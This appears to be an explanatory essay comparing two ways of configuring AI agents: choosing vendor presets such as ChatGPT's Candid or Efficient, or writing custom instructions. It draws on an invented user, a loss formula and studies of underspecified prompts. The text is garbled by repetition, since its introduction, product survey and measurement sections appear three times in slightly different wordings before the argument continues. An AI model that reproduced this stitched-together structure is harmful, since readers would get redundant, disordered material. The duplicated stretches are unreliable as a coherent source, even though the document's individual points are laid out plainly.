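# Choosing a prebuilt AI agent or writing your own goals: which serves the user's values better

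## The two ways of telling an AI agent what you want

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as sorting mail, comparing flights or booking a table, and works out many of the steps itself. It is usually built on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue and answer text. Before an agent can act for someone, that person has to tell it what they want. They can pick an agent whose behaviour somebody else has already set, or they can write down their goals and let the model work from them. It isn't obvious which of the two brings the agent's behaviour closer to what the person values.

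Nadia, an invented user, wants an assistant to answer routine mail, accept or decline invitations and book dinners for her family. She opens the settings of OpenAI's ChatGPT and finds a dropdown headed "Base style and tone". She dislikes flattery, so she picks the entry named Candid, which takes about ten seconds. Then she notices a text box for custom instructions and types, "Keep replies short. Accept nothing on a Sunday. Spend up to forty euros a head, and ask before writing to my boss." After ten minutes she is still thinking of more exceptions to add.

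Nadia picked a preset, a named setting inside one product. A preset is a small kind of prebuilt agent, an AI system that someone else has configured and that comes ready to use. A whole model is also a prebuilt agent, as is a persona, a character or manner that a developer gives a model through training or a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, placed before the conversation, that tell the model how to behave. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models write the system prompt directly, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* recommends this as the way to get much the same effect as the consumer text box. So a persona and a user's own instructions can work through the same mechanism and differ only in who wrote them.

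The menu is the set of prebuilt agents Nadia can pick from, and the default is the one she gets if she never opens the settings. The curator is whoever controls both, deciding which agents are on the menu, their names and order, and when to change or withdraw them. In ChatGPT, the curator is OpenAI.

### What the products offer at the end of 2026

ChatGPT's menu has seven options: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes Default as clear and neutral. According to the company, Candid gives straightforward answers that point out risks and gaps but are still encouraging. Efficient gives the answer first, then brief reasoning. Friendly acts as a sounding board that sets out trade-offs and occasionally asks a clarifying question. iClarified reported that users can also turn individual traits, such as warmth, up or down.

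OpenAI executive Fidji Simo made the case for a menu of presets in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, her post for the launch of the GPT-5.1 models in November 2025. One default cannot meet everyone's needs, she argued, and the model keeps the same capabilities under every preset. Before that launch, the menu included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). SD Times reported that OpenAI then turned Robot into Efficient and Listener into Friendly, and added three new presets. OpenAI said it had designed the options around what it had learned about how people naturally steer the model. If so, the menu is partly a summary of what earlier users wrote. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, formerly Nerd, to simplify the options and improve responses, and moved everyone who had selected it to the default, according to its *ChatGPT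 release notes*.

Such a preset addresses less of Nadia's problem than the preset names suggest. OpenAI states that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The personality does not necessarily carry over into things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as an email draft or a résumé, which follow the user's instructions and the context. Someone who picks Professional to get more formal letters has mostly changed how ChatGPT talks to her.

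Still, an agent's personality can affect what it says as well as how it says it. OpenAI publishes sample replies for each personality, including replies to a person who has waited an hour for an answer to a message and wonders whether they are overthinking it. The Candid reply is "Probably, yeah", while the Efficient reply is that nothing can be concluded without more data. This small difference in advice hardly matters for an agent that only chats, but it might matter for one that decides whether to send a second message.

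In ChatGPT, users write their own instructions in a text box. Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan can save 1,500 characters there, while subscribers to the other plans have had 5,000, or roughly 800 English words, since July 2026. Saved memories that conflict with a preset personality can override its traits, and instructions given mid-conversation can obscure them. Tom's Guide recommends combining a preset with written instructions, for example by selecting Professional and then writing an instruction to avoid corporate jargon. OpenAI lists comfort with business jargon among Professional's features, so this instruction cancels part of the preset.

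Once an assistant takes actions, other settings matter more than tone. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents for some of its higher-paying subscribers. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own, so these written instructions have real consequences. Permissions, however, come as a short menu. Since June, users have been able to have ChatGPT ask every time before it uses a connected app, ask before it changes anything, or ask only before important changes. None of these options covers Nadia's rule about her boss, so she has to write it out or accept more interruptions than she wants.

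Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a similar division under different names. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguishes account-wide instructions, instructions for a single project, and styles, which govern tone and format. A user can switch between styles, such as concise and explanatory, or create one from samples of her own writing, which shows Claude what she wants without describing it. At work, the owners of the company's account may also have written instructions that Claude follows in every conversation across the organisation, as Anthropic's *Set organization instructions* explains.

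Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* defines Gems as customized versions of its assistant Gemini; some came premade and users wrote others. Each had its own personality, goal and chat window. Pathak (2026) argues in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills* that this separation was a problem because people had to find the right Gem before it could help them. In *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*, Tokuno (2026) announced that Google would replace Gems with "skills", reusable custom instructions that a user can call up in any chat and combine. Google made the Gems in personal accounts read-only on 17 November 2026 and plans to remove them on 17 December, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*. When the software vendor behind *Gemini Gems Are Now Skills* (AI Toolbox, 2026) tried the premade Gems, some,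 such as Chess champ and Career guide, still appeared in the menu, but clicking on them did nothing.

OpenAI is similarly retiring custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configured and could publish for others. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for business customers. Plugins, which bundle reusable instructions with reference files and connected apps, are replacing them. People can share skills and plugins, so even after both retirements a user may still pick instructions that a stranger wrote. The self-contained character with its own name and window seems to be disappearing, and the user now assembles parts instead.

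### Three measures of "better aligned"

Suppose Nadia tries Candid for one month and her own instructions for another. To judge which month went better, someone has to choose a measure, and at least three are plausible.

One measure is how often the agent agrees with Nadia's own decisions. If she and the agent decide separately on the same fifty invitations and agree on 43, the agent's match rate is 86 percent. This rate is clear and easy to collect, but it counts a disagreement about a coffee the same as one about a wedding. Nadia also has to decide before she sees the agent's answer, because otherwise the agent may influence the decision it is supposed to predict.

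Another is how satisfied she is with the agent. Satisfaction has some value in itself, since an assistant who irritates you every morning is a worse assistant. But Nadia can only be pleased or displeased with what she notices. She sees a warm summary of the day but not the old friend's invitation that the agent declined for her.

The remaining yardstick is her interests on reflection, by which I mean roughly what she would want with fuller information and time to think.

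## The two ways of telling an AI agent what you want

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as sorting mail, comparing flights or booking a table, and works out many of the steps itself. It runs on a model, now usually a large language model, which has learned from a large amount of text how to continue and answer text. Before an agent can act for someone, that person has to tell it what they want. They can pick an agent whose behaviour somebody else has already set, or they can write down their aims and have the model work from the text. It isn't obvious which option brings the agent's behaviour closer to what the person values.

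Nadia, an invented user, wants an assistant to answer routine mail, accept or decline invitations and book dinners for her family. In the settings of OpenAI's ChatGPT, she finds a dropdown labelled "Base style and tone". She dislikes flattery, so she picks "Candid", which takes about ten seconds. She then starts typing in the text box for custom instructions. She tells the assistant to keep replies short, accept no invitations for Sundays, spend up to forty euros a head on dinners and ask before writing to her boss. Ten minutes later, she is still adding exceptions as she remembers them.

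Nadia picked a preset, a named setting inside one product. A preset is a small kind of prebuilt agent, an AI system that someone else has configured and that comes ready to use. A whole model is also a prebuilt agent, and so is a persona, a character or manner that a developer gives a model through training or a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, placed before the conversation, for how the model should behave. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models write the system prompt directly, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, it has much the same effect as the consumer text box. So a persona and a user's own instructions can work through the same mechanism and differ only in who wrote the text.

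The menu is the set of prebuilt agents Nadia can pick from, and the default is the one she gets if she never opens the settings. A curator controls both, deciding which agents are on the menu, what they are called, what order they appear in, and when to change or withdraw them. In ChatGPT, the curator is OpenAI.

### What the products offer at the end of 2026

ChatGPT's menu has seven options: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes Default as clear and neutral, and Candid as straightforward and encouraging while pointing out risks and gaps. According to the company, Efficient gives the answer first and then brief reasoning, while Friendly is a sounding board that sets out trade-offs and sometimes asks a clarifying question. Users can also adjust single traits such as warmth, iClarified reported.

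In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post for the launch of the GPT-5.1 models in November 2025, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo argued for a menu of presets because one default cannot meet everyone's needs. She said the model keeps the same capabilities under every preset. Before that launch, the menu held Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). SD Times reported that OpenAI then turned Robot into Efficient and Listener into Friendly, and added three new presets. OpenAI said the options reflected what it had learned about how people naturally steer the model. If so, the menu is partly based on what earlier users wrote. On 17 March 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, the former Nerd, and moved everyone who had selected it to the default.

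This kind of preset solves less of Nadia's problem than its name suggests. OpenAI states that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The personality does not necessarily affect things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as an email draft or a résumé, which follow the user's instructions and the context. Someone who picks Professional to get more formal letters will mostly change how ChatGPT talks to her.

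Still, an agent's manner can affect the content of what it says. OpenAI publishes sample replies for each personality, including replies to a person who has waited an hour for an answer to a message and wonders whether they are overthinking it. The Candid reply begins "Probably, yeah", while the Efficient reply is that nothing can be concluded without more data. This small difference in advice hardly matters for an agent that only chats, but it might matter for one that decides whether to send a second message.

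ChatGPT users can write their own instructions in a text box, which holds 1,500 characters on the free and low-cost Go plans and 5,000 on other plans, or roughly 800 words of English. They can also combine these instructions with a preset personality, as Tom's Guide recommends. Its example is to select Professional and then write an instruction to avoid corporate jargon. OpenAI lists comfort with business jargon among the features of Professional, so the instruction cancels part of the preset. Saved memories that conflict with a personality can also override its traits, and instructions given mid-conversation can obscure them.

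Once an assistant acts, other settings matter more than tone. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents for some of its higher-paying subscribers. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. This is the writing route, and what the user writes has real consequences. Permissions, however, come as a short menu. Since June, users have been able to have ChatGPT ask every time before it uses a connected app, ask before it changes anything, or ask only before important changes. Nadia's rule about her boss doesn't quite match any of these options, so she has to write it out or accept more interruptions than she wants.

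Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a similar division under different names. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, users can write instructions for their whole account and for a single project, and can choose a style, which governs tone and format. They can switch from a concise style to an explanatory one, or create a style from samples of their own writing instead of describing what they want. At work, the owners of a company's account can also set instructions that Claude follows in every conversation across the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*.

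Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* defines Gems as customized versions of its assistant, Gemini. Some came premade, and users wrote others. Each had its own personality, goal and chat window, and Pathak (2026), in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, argues that this separation was a problem because people had to find the right Gem before it could help them. Google is replacing Gems with "skills", which Tokuno (2026) announced for the company in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*. Skills are reusable custom instructions that a user can call up in any chat and combine. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*, reported that Google made the Gems in personal accounts read-only on 17 November 2026 and plans to remove them on 17 December. When the software vendor AI Toolbox tested premade Gems such as Chess champ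 and Career guide for its post *Gemini Gems Are Now Skills* (2026), they still appeared in the menu, but clicking on them did nothing.

OpenAI is doing something similar with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configured and could publish for others. Holders of personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for business customers. Plugins, which bundle reusable instructions with reference files and connected apps, are replacing custom GPTs. After both retirements, users can still pick instructions that a stranger wrote, because people can share skills and plugins. The self-contained character with its own name and window seems to be disappearing, and users now assemble parts instead.

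### Three measures of "better aligned"

Suppose Nadia tries Candid for a month and her own instructions for another. Judging which month went better requires choosing a standard, and at least three are plausible.

One way to check the agent is to measure how often it agrees with Nadia's own later decisions. Nadia and the agent decide separately on the same fifty invitations, and if they agree on 43, the agent's match rate is 86 percent. This rate is easy to calculate, but it gives a coffee and a wedding equal weight. Nadia also has to decide before she sees the agent's answer, because that answer might influence hers.

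Another is her satisfaction with the agent. This matters in itself, because an assistant who irritates you every morning is a worse assistant. But Nadia can only judge what she notices. She reads a warm summary of the day without knowing that the agent turned down an old friend's invitation.

A user's interests on reflection are roughly what she would want with fuller information and time to think. This is probably closest to what people mean by someone's values, but nobody can observe it directly. One can ask her again a month later, though she may have forgotten the details by then. Another option is to ask a doctor or an accountant what would have been good for her, but this may measure the expert's idea of a good life instead of hers.

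These measures can give different results. Suppose Nadia accepts too much, and ten of the 43 matching decisions were acceptances she came to regret. An agent that declined those ten and otherwise behaved identically would match her on only 33 of the fifty decisions, or 66 percent, but it might well serve her better. Whether she would like it is a separate question. She might resent the agent when it turned down the parties and only feel grateful once the week of the parties came.

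### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices indicate they want. A common reason to trust choices more is that people can say they want something without having to act on it. For example, Nadia may write that she wants blunt feedback, then switch to Friendly within a week of getting some.

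Her instructions are stated preferences. Her pick of Candid is limited evidence, even though a choice seems more trustworthy than a statement, because she chose from seven entries by name and short description before she had used any of them. It shows that she ranked Candid, as she understood it, above the other six, but not what she would have picked from a different list. Some settings reveal nothing about the person. A user who had Nerdy in February 2026 and Default in April may not have chosen the change, since OpenAI made it for everyone who still had Nerdy selected.

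A pick from seven entries also carries under three bits of information, enough to sort users into only seven groups, whereas 5,000 characters of text could in principle tell apart everyone alive. I don't think this difference is a decisive argument for writing your own goals.

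## The two ways of telling an AI agent what you want

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as sorting mail, comparing flights or booking a table, and works out many of the steps itself. It is built around a model, now usually a large language model, which has learned from a large amount of text how to continue and answer text. Before an agent can act for someone, that person has to tell it what they want. They can choose an agent whose behaviour someone else has already set, or they can write down their goals for the model to work from. It isn't obvious which brings the agent's behaviour closer to what the person values.

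Suppose a user named Nadia wants an assistant to answer routine mail, accept or decline invitations and book family dinners. In ChatGPT's settings, she finds a dropdown labelled "Base style and tone" and picks Candid because she dislikes flattery. This takes her about ten seconds. Then she notices a text box for custom instructions, where she tells the assistant to keep replies short, accept no Sunday invitations, spend up to forty euros a head on dinner, and ask before writing to her boss. After ten minutes, she is still remembering exceptions to add.

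Nadia picked a preset, a named setting inside one product. A preset is a small kind of prebuilt agent, which is an AI system that someone else has configured and that comes ready to use. A whole model is also a prebuilt agent, and so is a persona, a character or manner that a developer gives a model through training or a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that come before the conversation and tell the model how to behave. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models write the system prompt directly, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, it has much the same effect as the consumer text box. So a persona and a user's own instructions can work through the same mechanism and differ only in who wrote them.

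The menu is the set of prebuilt agents Nadia can choose from. The default is the agent she gets if she never opens the settings. The curator controls both, deciding which agents are on the menu, what they are called, what order they appear in, and when to change or withdraw them. In ChatGPT, the curator is OpenAI.

### What the products offer at the end of 2026

ChatGPT's menu has seven options: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes Default as clear and neutral, and Candid as straightforward about risks and gaps but still encouraging. It says Efficient gives the answer first, then brief reasoning, while Friendly acts as a sounding board that sets out trade-offs and occasionally asks a clarifying question. iClarified reported that users can also turn single traits, such as warmth, up or down.

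In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, her post for the launch of the GPT-5.1 models in November 2025, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo argued for a menu of presets because one default cannot meet everyone's needs. She said the model keeps the same capabilities under every preset. Before that launch, the menu held Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). SD Times reported that OpenAI then renamed Robot Efficient and Listener Friendly and added three new presets, saying that the options reflected what it had learned about how people naturally steer the model. If so, the menu partly summarizes what earlier users wrote. On 17 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company withdrew Nerdy, the former Nerd, and announced that it would move everyone who had selected it to the default.

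Presets like these address less of Nadia's problem than their names suggest. OpenAI says a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The personality doesn't necessarily carry over into what the user asks ChatGPT to write, such as an email draft or a résumé, which follows the user's instructions and the context. Someone who picks Professional hoping for more formal letters mostly changes how ChatGPT talks to her.

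Still, changing an agent's manner can also change what it says. In one of the sample exchanges OpenAI publishes for each personality, a person has waited an hour for an answer to a message and wonders whether they are overthinking it. The Candid reply begins "Probably, yeah", while the Efficient reply is that nothing can be concluded without more data. The two differ slightly in advice as well as in tone. That difference hardly matters if the agent only chats, but it might if the agent decides whether to send a second message.

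In ChatGPT, users write their own instructions in a text box. It holds 1,500 characters on the free and low-cost Go plans and 5,000, or about 800 English words, on other plans. Users can also combine the two routes. Tom's Guide suggests selecting the Professional preset and then writing an instruction to avoid corporate jargon. OpenAI lists comfort with business jargon among Professional's features, so the instruction cancels part of the preset. Saved memories that conflict with a preset personality can also override its traits, and instructions that the user gives mid-conversation can obscure them.

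Once an assistant acts, other settings matter more than tone. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents for some of its higher-paying subscribers. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Here the user writes the instructions, and the agent's actions have real consequences. But permissions also come as a short menu. Since June, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks before every use of a connected app, before making any change, or only before important changes. Nadia's rule about her boss falls between these options, so she has to write it out or accept more interruptions than she wants.

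Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a similar division under different names. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, a user can write instructions for her whole account or for a single project, and can choose a style, which governs tone and format. She can switch from a concise style to an explanatory one, or create a style from her own writing, which lets her show what she wants instead of describing it. At work, someone else may have already written some of the standing instructions, since the owners of a company's account can set text that Claude follows in every conversation across the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*.

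Google is replacing its Gems with "skills", reusable custom instructions that a user can call up in any chat and combine, as Tokuno (2026) announced for the company in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*. Gems are customized versions of Google's assistant Gemini (*Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps*); some came premade and users wrote others. Each had its own personality, goal and chat window. Pathak (2026) argues in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills* that this separation was a problem because people had to find the right Gem before it could help them. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* that Google made the Gems in personal accounts read-only on 17 November 2026 and plans to remove them on 17 December. In a test for *Gemini Gems Are Now Skills* (2026), a post by the software vendor AI Toolbox, premade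 Gems such as Chess champ and Career guide still appeared on the menu but did nothing when clicked.

OpenAI is doing something similar with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configured and could publish for others. Holders of personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, and *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. Their successors are plugins, which bundle reusable instructions with reference files and connected apps. People can share skills and plugins, so even after both retirements a user may still pick instructions that a stranger wrote. The self-contained character with its own window seems to be disappearing, and the user now assembles parts.

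### Three measures of "better aligned"

Suppose Nadia tries Candid for a month and her own instructions for another. To judge which month went better, someone has to choose a standard, and at least three are plausible.

One way to check the agent is to compare its decisions with the ones Nadia later makes herself. If they decide separately on the same fifty invitations and agree on 43, the agent's match rate is 86 percent. This rate is easy to calculate, but it counts a disagreement about a coffee as much as one about a wedding. Nadia also has to decide without seeing the agent's answer, because it could influence hers.

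Another is satisfaction, or how pleased Nadia is with the agent. This matters in itself, because an assistant who grates on you every morning is a worse assistant. But her satisfaction depends only on what she notices. She reads a warm summary of the day without learning that the agent turned down an old friend's invitation on her behalf.

The user's interests on reflection are roughly what she would want with fuller information and time to think. They are probably closest to what people mean by someone's values, but nobody can observe them directly. One way to estimate them is to ask her again a month later, though she may have forgotten the details. Another is to ask a doctor or an accountant what would have been good for her, which risks measuring the expert's idea of a good life instead of hers.

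The measures can rank agents differently. Suppose Nadia accepts too much and came to regret ten of the 43 matching decisions, all of them acceptances. An agent that declined those ten but otherwise behaved identically would match her on only 33 of the fifty decisions, or 66 percent, yet it might well serve her better, whether or not she liked it.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they want, their stated preferences, from what their choices indicate, their revealed preferences. A common reason to trust choices more is that people can say they want something without having to live with it. For example, Nadia may write that she wants blunt feedback, then switch to the Friendly agent within a week of getting some.

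Her instructions are stated preferences, whereas her pick of Candid is a choice. The choice is limited evidence of what she wants, even though it looks more trustworthy than the instructions, because she chose from seven options by name and short description before she had used any of them. We can infer that she preferred Candid, as she understood it, to the other six, but not what she would have chosen from a different list. A person's current setting also isn't always one she chose. A user who had picked Nerdy may now be on Default only because OpenAI moved her there when it withdrew the preset.

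Choosing from seven prebuilt agents also conveys less than three bits of information, since it can only sort users into seven groups. In principle, 5,000 characters of text could distinguish everyone alive. That doesn't necessarily make writing better, because a designer has already worked out each prebuilt agent in detail.

Companies also infer what users want from their choices and design products accordingly. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the default permissions for people who newly connect their health data to ChatGPT. Unless they have altered their general settings, ChatGPT can now use the data when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to allow this. But those users were choosing among the permissions OpenAI offered, and people who connect their records later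 may be more cautious. Newcomers who would not have chosen this now have to find the setting and change it.

### Where each route loses something

Writing your own goals can go wrong at two steps. First, Nadia has to put what she wants into words, and she will leave things out, such as the fact that her father can't manage stairs. Some wants are also hard to describe. When OpenAI released a feature in June 2026 that lets users demonstrate a workflow on screen, it recommended the feature for tasks that are easier to show than to describe. Second, the model has to turn her words into behaviour, and it may misread an instruction or drop one of several. With its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted the user, and the company may pause the conversation when the monitoring finds one.

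Picking a prebuilt agent can go wrong in three ways. None of the available agents may fit Nadia, so even the best choice won't give her all she wants. A label may mislead her, as "Professional" would if she wanted formal letters. Or she may pick badly even when the labels are accurate, because she goes by what sounds pleasant or never looks past the default.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let V(x) be how well agent x serves Nadia on whichever yardstick one has chosen. Call the best agent anyone could build for her *b*, the best one on the menu *m*, and the one she picks *p*. Call an agent that did exactly what her text asks *t*, and the agent she really gets from her text *w*. Then:

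- loss from picking = [V(b) − V(m)] + [V(m) − V(p)]
- loss from writing = [V(b) − V(t)] + [V(t) − V(w)]

The bracket V(b) − V(m) is the menu regret, which is how much worse the best agent on the menu is for her than the best possible agent. The bracket beside it is the damage from misleading labels and poor choices. Neither can be negative. On the writing side, V(t) − V(w) can be negative, because the model can do better than her text. For example, if it asks whether anyone in the party has trouble with stairs, it makes up for part of what she failed to say.

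Picking is better when its total loss is smaller. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *b* scores 100, *m* 80, *p* 65, *t* 75 and *w* 70. Picking then loses 35 points and writing loses 30, so writing is better for Nadia. If clearer labels on the presets helped her find *m*, picking would lose only 20 and would be the better choice. If her wants were more unusual and *m* dropped to 60, writing would be better again, however good the labels were. All five scores depend on how the results are measured, and they leave out the ten minutes she spent typing.

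The losses are also unlikely to be independent. If Nadia has never noticed that she accepts too many invitations, she won't write it down or look for an agent that corrects it.

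## What is lost when people write their own goals

A written goal can go wrong even when the agent obeys it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would pay $20 to shorten her trip by an hour. One ticket costs $1,100 and takes 25 hours, and another costs $1,000 and takes 50. If we include the value of her time, the first costs $1,600 and the second $2,000. The agent buys the second, as she asked, and she is $400 worse off than if it had bought the first.

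In the notation for Nadia's losses, this loss is entirely V(b) − V(t), the part that comes from the text itself. An agent that followed instructions better would buy the same ticket. The traveller could tell the agent what an hour is worth to her, though most people find it hard to put a number on that. She could also rule out long layovers, but then the agent might route her through a country where she needs a transit visa. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra compare a prompt to what economists call an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation. The model fills the gaps from its training, and the user can't easily see how.

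### What people leave out

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people forget to mention. For two weeks they collected three junior researchers' conversations with a deep research agent, which searches the literature in many steps and writes a report with citations. They picked conversations in which a researcher had read an answer and then reworded the question, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last wording contained something new. Of those 176 first questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample was only three people, and some of the additions may have been things the researchers learned from the first answer and couldn't have written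 earlier.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such omissions by having a model strip the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. For example, a question about NSAIDs, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, became a question about pain relievers. Three research agents answered both versions, and a grading model scored every answer against the complete question. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores significantly for most agents on most benchmarks. Removing preferences usually lowered them less. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, so a user who had left something out would get a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question, usually with no warning.

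The agents mostly didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those of agents that had noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice only the worst gaps. The agents' searches also contained more words that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, probably because the agents were filling the gaps with what they had learned in training.

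People also leave out things they already know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which annotators had to reproduce a complete instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34 percent of the time, although they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

One possible reason is that people assume the AI already thinks as they do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) describes this with a formula. Let θ be how far a person's taste lies from the average, and ρ how strongly she projects her own taste onto the AI. Her average loss from using an agent that doesn't adapt to her is θ², but she expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². If θ is 2 and ρ is 0.5, she expects a loss of 1 when the true loss is 4. The formula is about the decision to delegate, but someone who makes this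 mistake also has little reason to write a longer prompt.

People can leave out very ordinary facts when they describe what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without checking back. One agent judged its user's taste well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, apparently because nobody had told it he had one.

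Leaving out a requirement does no harm if the model meets it anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens with sixty requirements for three applications. One was a trip adviser, whose developer might never think to tell it to mention visas. In 41.1 percent of the cases where a prompt left a requirement out, the model still met it more than 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, but 22.9 percent for conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations. So Nadia should probably spend her ten minutes on exceptions. She may not need to ask for a summary at the top of a long reply, but a model is unlikely to check with her before writing to her boss unless she tells it to.

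Writing down every requirement can make a model less reliable at meeting them. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7 percent of the time on average. With nineteen in the same prompt, the figure fell to 85.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Meta's smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models met many others less often without any obvious conflict. When the researchers used an automatic search to decide which requirements to keep, the prompts became more than 40 percent shorter, and Llama met slightly more of the requirements overall.

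A user can't easily copy this trick because she would have to know what the model does by default, and those defaults change. When the researchers swapped a model for a newer version, performance fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably guess more requirements and handle long prompts better. But no model can guess that Nadia's father has trouble with stairs unless it has some information about him.

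### Written goals compared with past choices

If people struggle to describe what they want, an agent might learn it from their past choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States, recruited online between February and April 2026. Each subject first made thirteen choices between two lotteries, each a set of possible payments with known probabilities. The screen also showed summary figures such as the average payment and its variability. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to stay on the page for at least a minute.

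Later the subjects made thirteen new choices between similar lotteries. One decision, either the subject's own or an agent's, determined a bonus, so subjects had a reason to choose honestly and to write a useful prompt. They didn't know the experimenters would use the new choices to grade the agents. Someone who knew might have tried to stay consistent with her prompt.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their match rates on the new choices were as follows:

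| What the agent knew about the subject | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt the subject wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the subject's thirteen choices | 73% |
| All thirteen choices | 74% |

The agent given a person's choices scored only three percentage points higher than the agent given their prompt, or less than half a decision in thirteen, though this is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference looks more substantial against the 65 percent scored by an agent given neither, because the prompt added six points to that and the choices added nine. There may not have been much more to learn from the choices, since a standard economic model of risk-taking fitted to the same thirteen choices reached 75 percent, which is not statistically different from Claude's result.

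Two choices were enough to equal the prompt when they came from hard questions or from questions designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. Easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, weren't enough, presumably because almost everyone answers them the same way.

I find this the most interesting result for someone choosing between a menu and a text box. Two either-or questions can sort people into only four groups, so in principle four ready-made agents and a two-question quiz could do as well at this task as a prompt that each person writes for herself. Ellis and Huang didn't test such a menu, and it may suit lotteries unusually well, because much of the difference between people may be in how much risk they accept. Nadia's invitations, by contrast, depend on who is asking, which day it is and whether her father is coming.

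The prompts seem to be weak because of what people wrote in them. When Claude wrote a prompt from a subject's thirteen choices, an agent using that prompt did about as well as one using the choices. A written prompt can therefore convey most of what the choices reveal, though this doesn't mean that the subjects could have written Claude's prompts. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects'. Claude also used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while the subjects were more likely to write "highest" and "chance". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results overall but was worse at writing the prompts. The prompts it wrote reached only 71 percent, while GPT-5.4 reached 74 percent with Claude's.

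Some people's preferences are also harder to put into a rule. Given a choice between $30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $40, many people take the certain $30 (the prizes are invented, but the experiment used the same probabilities). When both probabilities are divided by four, leaving a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $40, some of the same people switch to the larger prize. This reversal is a version of the Allais paradox, and it violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The rule "I prefer the safer option" would fit these people's first choice but not their second.

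The questions could detect four reversals of this general kind, and three quarters of the subjects showed at least one. Among the rest, prompts and choices worked about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for prompts and 2.6 points lower for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who showed reversals have preferences with more dimensions, which their choices combine without the subjects having to spell them out.

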